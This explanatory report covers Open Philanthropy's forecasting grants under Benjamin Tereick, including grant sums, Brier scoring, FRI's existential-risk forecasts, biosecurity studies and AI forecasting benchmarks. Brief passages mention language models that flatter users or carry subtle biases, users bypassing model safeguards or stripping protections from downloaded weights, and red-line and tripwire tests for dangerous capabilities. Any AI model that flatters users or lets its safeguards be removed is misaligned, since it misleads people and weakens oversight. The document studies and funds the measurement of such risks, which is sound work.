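# Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants program under Benjamin Tereick

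## What was the program for, and where did its money go?

The forecasting program made grants for Open Philanthropy, a large US funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It supported research, websites, software and workshops meant to help people estimate the probabilities of future events and use those estimates in important decisions. The economist Benjamin Tereick led the work from August 2023. The funder announced forecasting as an official focus area in February 2024 and later renamed it the Forecasting Fund. It closed the fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants through its other funds.

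Open Philanthropy began making forecasting grants in 2015, before it had a forecasting program. Until Tereick arrived, its AI governance team, under Luke Muehlhauser, was responsible for them. Tereick came from the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, where, according to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Benjamin Tereick*, he studied how to motivate forecasters and combine their estimates on questions about the distant future or possible catastrophes. Javier Prieto moved to the program from Muehlhauser's team, giving it two full-time employees by January 2024. They also ran Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the foundation Good Ventures.

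### Judgmental forecasting and the Brier score

Many questions that matter to governments lack the large sets of structured data that weather services and trading firms use to calculate probabilities. There is no long series of past nuclear wars for estimating the chance of a future one, and a new technology has no record at all. Forecasters have to weigh whatever evidence exists and choose a probability themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects on AI and forecasting that closed in February 2026, referred to this as judgmental forecasting.

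A numerical forecast is clearer than a word like "probably", which a reader may take to mean 60% or 90%, and anyone can check it once the outcome is known. Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that this checking is useful, because selecting people with good records, training them and combining their estimates makes forecasts more accurate. The people with the best records in his tournaments became known as superforecasters.

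The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a treaty a 70% chance of passing, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that is a useful baseline for a forecaster who adds no information.

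The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the treaty's true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect a worse score, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, when the true chance is *p* and the stated chance is *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when the forecaster reports the true chance. The second depends on how uncertain the event is, and forecasters can't remove it through skill. Brier scores therefore allow a fair comparison only between forecasters who answered the same questions, or questions of similar difficulty.

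Forecasts also can't be scored until the outcome is known. Though only a small inconvenience for elections, this is a serious problem for catastrophes that may be decades away or never happen. Questions about such catastrophes were among the program's top priorities.

### The stated aims

Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, said the main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions, and named two kinds of project that could do so. One would get more decision-makers to use forecasting, and the other would produce accurate forecasts on questions whose answers could plausibly change their decisions. The two aims depend on each other, since forecasts do little to improve decisions unless they are accurate and decision-makers use them.

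A forecast can be accurate without meeting the second aim. The later call for proposals gave the example of an election candidate whose chance of winning moves from 45% to 60%. The election may be important, but the shift does not clearly imply what most people should do. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some policy or event happens, is often more useful. For example, an estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax is directly relevant to whether to adopt the tax.

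Tereick wrote that the team did not yet know which type of project was most promising and would probably fund a variety. It would also keep supporting forecasting research and the forecasting community, which he regarded as prerequisites for the rest. In replies to readers of the announcement, he added that Open Philanthropy had made past grants partly to inform its own decisions, and that this aim would play an important role in future grants.

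In practice the program supported four kinds of work:

- platforms and practical forecasting tools, including tools that use AI to make forecasts better or cheaper
- research on methods, especially for questions that are hard to measure
- tournaments on questions relevant to the funder's other focus areas
- projects promoting the use of forecasts in high-stakes decisions.

On paper, at least, the program moved away from supporting a community and towards influencing particular decisions. An early version of its web page, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, gave the goal as supporting people and organizations in the forecasting community to improve how crucial decisions are made. By 2025, a revised version gave the goal as enabling good forecasts and making sure that decision-makers took them into account. It also put more weight on global catastrophic risks, such as a severe pandemic or an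 AI catastrophe, and mentioned AI forecasting tools for the first time.

### The grants

The table divides the main grants at August 2023, when Tereick arrived. Open Philanthropy made the grants in the upper half without him, although some of them were still funding work after he joined.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before August 2023** | | | |
| University of Pennsylvania | March 2016 | $500,000 | Philip Tetlock's forecasting research |
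| Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), University of Maryland | 2021 | $7,993,780 | Two forecasting platforms for policymakers' questions |
| Metaculus | 2022 | $5,500,000 | Public forecasting platform and services |
| Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) | December 2022 | $6,305,675 | Research on forecasting methods; a new platform |
| Metaculus | April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Public forecasting platform |
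| *Subtotal* | | *$23,299,455* | |
| **From August 2023** | | | |
| Metaculus | April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Public forecasting platform |
| Sage | 2024 | $550,000 | Forecasting software |
| RAND Corporation | August 2024 | $3,400,000 | Forecasting platform for RAND's own work |
| Sage | November 2024 | $7,275 | Questions about AI progress in 2025 |
| FRI | February 2025 | $10,080,000 | General support over three years |
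| FutureSearch | May 2025 | $356,000 | Automating the writing of forecasting questions |
| Mantic | after August 2023 | $610,000 | AI forecasting |
| Swift Centre | after August 2023 | $200,000 | Workshops for UK policymakers |
| *Subtotal* | | *$17,953,275* | |

FRI, a research nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, received the second-largest award before Tereick arrived and the largest afterwards. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, a copy of the funder's grant description, puts the first award at two grants totaling $6.3 million over three years. The second award also consisted of two grants over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. It funded work to study how to forecast existential risks, estimate those risks and look for early warning signs. Support for FRI therefore rose from about $2.1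 million a year to about $3.4 million. Three smaller awards to FRI, totaling $285,000, would not change either subtotal much.

The program's stated total eventually passed $50 million. The early version of its focus-area page gave a total of 22 grants and more than $26 million, and the 2025 version gave 31 grants and more than $44 million. The increase of nine grants and about $18 million almost exactly matches the eight rows in the lower half of the table, one of which combines two grants. The early count therefore probably stopped before the Metaculus grant of April 2024, and nearly all of its $26 million would predate Tereick. That $26 million is about 59% of the $44 million, or slightly over half of a $50 million total.

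Smaller awards make up part of the gap between that $26 million and the first subtotal. Open Philanthropy paid $456,500 in three grants to Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, for forecasts on COVID-19 and H5N1 bird flu, and for a review of the risk from power-seeking AI.

The other gap, some $6 million between the 2025 count and the final total, is harder to assign to particular recipients. In the spring of 2025, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the public grants database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the funder's work because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger, 2025). Some of the late money may also have gone through the call for proposals on AI and forecasting, through which the team planned to give $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000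 to $1 million. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving told applicants that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

FRI received 56% of the $18 million in the lower half of the table. If none of the missing $6 million went to FRI, its share of everything committed after Tereick arrived falls to about 42%. Either way, FRI was by far the largest recipient, although Tereick had said he did not know which approach would work best. Most of the variety he promised came in small sums, with Sage, FutureSearch, Mantic and the Swift Centre together receiving about $1.7 million.

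Spending was concentrated before Tereick too. Across both periods, FRI, Metaculus, ARLIS and RAND received about $39 million, nearly nine tenths of the $44 million counted in 2025. Forecasting was a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending. Tereick estimated in 2024 that it had received about 1% of the total, and he did not expect this to change dramatically. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025.

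### What the platforms and tools were for

Three of the grantees ran platforms, each for a different audience. Open Philanthropy funded ARLIS, a university laboratory that works on intelligence and security, to develop two platforms for policymakers. One result was INFER, a site that collected forecasts on policy questions. Muehlhauser handled that grant, the largest single award before 2025, and Tereick had no part in it.

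Tereick did recommend the award to RAND, a US research organization that advises governments. It was formally a gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*, Matheny allocated the $3.4 million, spread over two years, to a platform that professional forecasters and RAND staff would use to inform RAND's own work. The design is meant to get forecasts to decision-makers more directly than a public website would, since RAND's analysts already write for policymakers and can use the forecasts in their reports.

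Metaculus is such a website. Anyone can enter probabilities on its questions, and the site combines the answers and scores them once the outcome is known. It also sells organizations forecasting services, including tournaments on topics they choose and forecasts from a selected group of professionals. According to Open Philanthropy's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development*, the 2022 grant was meant to give the funder, its grantees and others better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* gave nearly the same reasons, citing more accurate forecasts on AI and biosecurity and better decisions by people working in those areas.

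Organizations outside the funder did consult Metaculus. When the US government was cutting foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell (2025), a charity evaluator with money to allocate, gathered forecasts of future cuts from 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters, its own research staff and Metaculus users. It concluded that large cuts to health aid were plausible but that future changes were hard to predict with any confidence. GiveWell planned to keep collecting forecasts as one of many inputs.

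Sage, a small software developer, made tools for individuals. Fatebook lets people record predictions with probabilities, enter the results later, and see how often events they gave a 70% chance happened. Quantified Intuitions offers exercises in estimating probabilities. Open Philanthropy paid $550,000 to develop and maintain this software. Longterm Wiki's *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions* (2026) lists a separate $7,275 contract for a set of questions about AI progress in 2025.

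The grant to FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, addressed a different shortage, the lack of precise questions to forecast. Open Philanthropy considered writing such questions a key bottleneck to wider use of forecasting. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation* describes research on automating this task, with results that anyone could use for free.

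Only one of these grants, $200,000 to a forecasting organization called the Swift Centre, was specifically for teaching decision-makers to use forecasts. It funded a series of workshops for UK policymakers and a public report on their content. That grant and the one for the RAND platform, which served a policy organization from the inside, were the most directly tied to the first of Tereick's two aims. Together they come to $3.6 million, or a fifth of the money in the table's later grants. The division is rough, because FRI's award also covered work to make forecasts more relevant to policy. Still, most of the money went to producing forecasts and studying how to produce them, and comparatively little went to helping the people who were supposed to act on them.

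### Grants from the AI risk budget

Several of the same organizations also received money from Open Philanthropy's separate budget for risks from advanced AI, which Coefficient Giving now calls Navigating Transformative AI. This money is easy to mistake for forecasting grants in lists that group grants by recipient.

RAND is the largest case. Open Philanthropy made it another gift, of $6 million, also to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he directed the money to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Trevor Levin of the AI governance and policy team recommended the gift. Open Philanthropy also gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments that compared the forecasts of large language models with those of humans, and gave FRI $100,000 to work with the laboratory of the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt on a forecasting benchmark for language models. Both smaller grants came out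 of a call for ways to test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Counting all three as forecasting grants would inflate the lower half of the table by $6.6 million, or more than a third.

A grant's subject does not reliably show which Open Philanthropy budget it came from. Epoch AI studies trends in machine learning, partly to help forecast the development of advanced AI, but its $4.1 million grant in February 2025 came from the AI risk budget, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. Open Philanthropy also paid the Swift Centre $115,200 from its farm animal welfare budget for a forecasting project on alternative proteins.

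Some older grants moved in the other direction, into the forecasting category. After the 2024 announcement, Tereick told readers that many early forecasting projects did not yet carry the forecasting label, and his team then updated the database. This apparently changed the label on a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for a tournament on the future of machine learning. The contract's original description placed it under AI risk, but Open Philanthropy's later list places it under forecasting. Hypermind, another forecasting company, worked with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development under a $121,124 contract. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* also gives AI risk as that contract's focus area. The program's total for the years before Tereick thus includes at least some money that Open Philanthropy originally gave for another purpose, though the sums are small.

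Berger wrote in 2025 that Tereick's team had also helped the technical AI safety team make its grants for benchmarks that test whether language models can do the forecasting themselves. The forecasting program therefore contributed to some work outside its own budget.

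## What did the grantees learn about AI risk?

Forecasters may have to wait decades for any feedback on their estimates of AI catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described a second obstacle, which is that it is hard to find near-term events that reliably stand in for the long-run outcome.

Waiting to see what happens would not settle much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 2%. If the century passes without one, their Brier scores will be 0.0144 and 0.0004, both close to perfect. The first forecaster gave that outcome an 88% chance and the second 98%, so a century without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower number.

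FRI, the program's largest grantee, dealt with the long wait to score distant forecasts partly by also asking about nearer events. For questions beyond 2030, it also used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters give their own estimates and predict those of other experts and superforecasters. Those who predict the others best score highest. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about questions nobody can score yet, but it rewards them for predicting opinions, which may be wrong. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, noted some evidence that people who do well at this are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unknown whether that holds over decades.

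### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI used both methods in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts mostly worked in universities, research laboratories and think tanks, and about 30 of them specialized in AI.

The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an analysis that uses its forecasts, participants first answered alone. They then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. FRI also had superforecasters and experts debate each other, and paid bonuses for written arguments that persuaded people.

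In the median AI forecasts that Hadshar gives, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
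| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Experts gave a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 almost six times as high as superforecasters did, and a probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI one. But when FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

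The teams' notes show two main disputes. The first was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Doubters thought it might need new breakthroughs, while others replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted. The second was whether AI could plausibly kill so many people. Skeptics pointed to the logistics, the millions of people in remote places and the likelihood that humans would defend themselves. Their opponents listed possible methods, including biological and nuclear weapons, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

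Different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or transform the world to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what such systems would do.

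Four months of discussion barely narrowed the disagreement about AI risk. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggested that people look for evidence confirming their views when embarrassing feedback is far away. In support, it reported that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

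The format may have contributed to the tournament's failure to persuade people. In comments on FRI's announcement, one participant doubted that written threads, where people reply at different times, suited such complex subjects. Another said they usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. The tournament is better evidence that this kind of exchange failed to persuade people than that nothing could persuade them.

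Other comments raised problems with the numbers. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts' medians are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had measured it.

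Reciprocal scoring did not resolve the dispute. People who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk, and the top fifth of AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, though that group was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, possibly because many of them had spent years discussing forecasts together.

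The tournament ended ten months before Tereick joined Open Philanthropy, so any funding it received from Open Philanthropy predates him. Open Philanthropy had supported Tetlock's planning work for FRI in October 2021, according to its grant page. It made its first general grants to the institute two months after the tournament ended.

### The first 38 outcomes

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

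However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. FRI attributed the rules' success to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules may do less well when something unusual happens, which is when a forecast of catastrophe would matter most.

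Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
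| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. As single forecasts, the two probabilities in the last row have Brier scores of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 baseline. The experts' 0.84 is only slightly better than the 0.95, although they thought the result almost four times as likely. Brier scores distinguish poorly between very low probabilities, which also makes forecasts of catastrophe hard to judge.

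The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where they again expected faster progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. If specialists tend to be optimistic about progress in their own fields, that would help explain why the two groups tied overall while differing on AI.

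Other forecasters have done better on AI over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares five median forecasts, made about a year ahead, with the results. Two were nearly exact, including a forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low on two other tests and too high on one. Open Philanthropy's forecasting program had paid Sage for a set of questions on the same subject. The forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison were predicting less far ahead and had more recent models to judge from, so their record does not show that long-range forecasts of AI have improved.

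Near-term results can show whether someone has a realistic view of how fast AI is improving. They therefore count against one reason for the superforecasters' low risk estimates, their expectation that powerful AI was far off. They tell us much less about whether such AI would kill people. FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

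One reason may be that the two sides often expected similar things in the short run. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes much more agreement about near-term AI developments than about AI risk. When two forecasters give the same probability, no outcome can favor one over the other. FRI later brought together 22 people to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their beliefs. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%.

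The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

FRI did the accuracy check after receiving its $10 million general grant under Tereick. The forecasting program probably paid for at least part of the check, though FRI doesn't name a funder in its summary.

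### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament stopped collecting forecasts in October 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. FRI set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to follow opinion as the technology changes, with monthly surveys over three years. According to a summary of FRI's introduction to the panel, it has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Panel members answer questions about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have.

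Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists $1,071,000 over two years for this project, from the AI risk budget rather than Tereick's forecasting budget. The surveys began in mid-2025, so the grant almost certainly came after Tereick's arrival.

In the first results, experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The survey also asked panelists what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the article misreported the result, 23%, as the odds of rapid progress. A panelist could expect 23% of colleagues to judge progress rapid while thinking it very unlikely that a majority would. FRI revised its report after readers noticed the mistake, according to the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

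By spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have larger effects. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 with answers to the same question nine months earlier. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. The superforecasters had not moved toward the experts in this way during the tournament's debates, though this question was about AI's impact rather than its danger.

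The two groups also gave similar dates for AGI, which the panel defined as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters had given only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, though under a different definition.

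One near-term forecast soon looked too low. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that models can complete. In April 2026 the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The rise since April was already more than four-fifths of what the median expert had predicted by the end of the year.

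The panel turned to catastrophic risk in its next survey, which FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes. FRI asked for forecasts under slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, was:

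| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecasters' risk estimate for 2100 rises fivefold with rapid AI progress. Some of that difference may reflect other things they expect in a world of rapid progress, so it doesn't directly measure how much slowing AI down would help. Their 10% estimate under rapid progress is still lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming rapid progress. Opinions may have changed since 2022, or the gap may come from the choice of experts, since the panel draws on a wider range of professions.

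Panelists thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters therefore doubted AI catastrophe without believing that AI is generally safe.

FRI also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count this, because Anthropic had already released both models. The question covered only one form of intervention, so forecasters who correctly expected governments to intervene soon could still receive no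 credit.

### AI and biological risk

FRI's study of AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, tied its risk estimates more closely to specific capabilities and policies. FRI asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. It then asked how that chance would change if AI could do certain things, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

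In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

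The same experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. Forecasters who think an achievement is years away may imagine that it would come with many other dangerous abilities. If they then learn that a model has passed the test early, they might reasonably decide that the test was less informative than it had seemed.

To estimate the effect of safeguards, FRI first asked participants to assume that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert's estimate was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when participants also assumed that AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). FRI also asked about keeping the most capable models'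 weights private, so that users could not download a model and remove its protections. The figures are judgments about policies that did not yet exist, and they depend on companies and governments making the safeguards work.

A laboratory trial in 2025 then surprised forecasters in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with language models, some of which had no biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

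Superforecasters' estimates of 8% and 16% came closest, and virologists' estimates of 30% and 40% were furthest off. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems appropriate. If the groups were roughly equal in size, only about five people succeeded without AI and four with it, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. The models also dated from mid-2025.

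Neither write-up names a funder. If FRI's general grants paid for the original study, most of the money probably came from grants made before Tereick's tenure, because the survey took place no later than early 2025. Work on the trial began in August 2025, after the program's larger grant under him.

### Red lines and tripwires

Conditional forecasts like these could help developers decide which test results should prompt them to act. A red line is a level of danger that developers commit not to cross, and a tripwire is a test result that indicates a dangerous capability and means extra precautions are needed. To use either, someone has to choose an exact test and passing score, and judge what a pass would imply about the risk.

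After Tereick arrived, Open Philanthropy funded two FRI projects on this problem from its AI risk budget. The first was a three-month project on red-line tests. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Red-line Evaluations* (2024) lists $125,000 for it in April 2024, from a funding stream for studying the real-world effects of systems built on language models. Open Philanthropy then gave FRI $358,850 to define tripwire tests and forecast their results.

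The biological studies show how much the choice of test matters. A tripwire set at the level of top virologists on the written test would have gone off in April 2025, but one that required AI to help novices in a laboratory would not have that summer. The laboratory trial measured something closer to the danger itself, but it took eight weeks and 153 volunteers, and developers would need to repeat it as models improved.

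## Can AI systems do the forecasting themselves?

The forecasting program's last large plan was to pay for AI that could do much of the forecasters' work. Its call for proposals, "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning", written mainly by Tereick and Prieto, offered $8–10 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Coefficient Giving expected AI to match superforecasters soon, and thought leading models might do so before 2030 even without special training for the task. Models comparable to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o already did about as well as average human forecasters, and accuracy was rising with the computing power used in training. AI forecasters would also be much cheaper than a team of people and could answer many questions at once.

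For the forecasting half of the call, the team wanted systems that answer forecasting questions directly and tools that help with related tasks. A tool might write new questions, sketch scenarios, or break a vague question about a policy's overall effect into measurable parts. Other tools would explain the reasoning behind a forecast, since a good track record alone often fails to convince decision-makers.

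The "sound reasoning" half concerned the models that people already consult in law, academia and policy. Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to fix glaring errors, such as invented court cases, because these are bad for business, but thought they had less reason to fix subtle biases or mild flattery that users enjoy. It therefore wanted tests of whether models are truthful and consistent, and tools such as fact-checkers and a program that reads a debate and suggests bets the two sides could make. The team was less sure of its ideas here and expected to fund fewer such projects.

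The team had also considered whether this work might speed up AI development, for example by producing useful training data. It thought the net effect was more likely to be good, because the sums were modest and the projects would mostly apply existing models, possibly making them more transparent and better calibrated. It also tried to exclude work that would make models better at acting independently or deceiving people. The small budget is the most convincing of these points. The exclusion would be hard to apply to forecasting systems, because Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) concludes that such systems forecast better when they can search repeatedly and decide what to look up next, which is a form of independent action.

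### What Mantic and FutureSearch produced

Open Philanthropy had already made two grants for AI forecasting under Tereick. Its *Mantic — AI Forecasting Research* lists a $610,000 grant in September 2024 to the company Mantic to make language models better at forecasting and to apply the technology to AI governance.

Mantic later trained a model to forecast, starting from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and modify. According to Metaculus, the training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on questions from the second quarter of 2025, which put it about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But the answers to those questions were already known, and models can pick up known answers in training or find them while searching. Metaculus therefore doesn't accept such tests as proof that AI equals the best humans.

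Mantic has also done well on questions about the future, though possibly with a different model. Its system came fourth of 173 in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest for AI forecasters. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that it was then fifth in the Summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the rival company Preseen, compared such results to exhibition matches. The results also don't show whether anyone working on AI governance used Mantic's forecasts.

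FutureSearch's grant was for automating the writing of questions. It is hard to say how far that work got, but the company also builds forecasters, which other people have scored. Its bot's average score in the spring contest would have put it in the top five, but Metaculus ranks bots by total score, and the bot came 41st because it answered only 51 of 297 questions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) published forecasts and explanations from both companies beside forecasts from experts and Metaculus users.

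### How ForecastBench works

FRI's ForecastBench avoids the problem of known answers by using only questions about events that have not happened yet. It also generates half of its questions automatically. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe a system that collects possible questions every night and releases a new set every two weeks. By October 2025 each set had 500 questions of two types:

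- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including those of Metaculus and RAND, both grantees of the program. One asked whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030.
- Dataset questions come from filling in templates with regularly updated figures. One asked whether riots in the Philippines over a particular month would exceed their recent average.

For a human baseline, FRI had superforecasters and members of the public answer 200 questions in July 2024. The best models at the time did about as well as the public's median forecast and clearly worse than the superforecasters.

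Open Philanthropy supported ForecastBench with $100,000 from its AI risk budget. FRI runs the benchmark with its own staff, so the forecasting program's general grants to FRI probably helped pay for it too.

Newer models never answered the superforecasters' questions, so FRI adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by how far the market price was from the outcome. On dataset questions, it uses a statistical model to estimate question difficulty and forecaster skill together. FRI then compares the newer models with superforecasters indirectly, using older models that answered some of the same questions as the newer ones.

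### From a modest gap to likely parity

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of large language models, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

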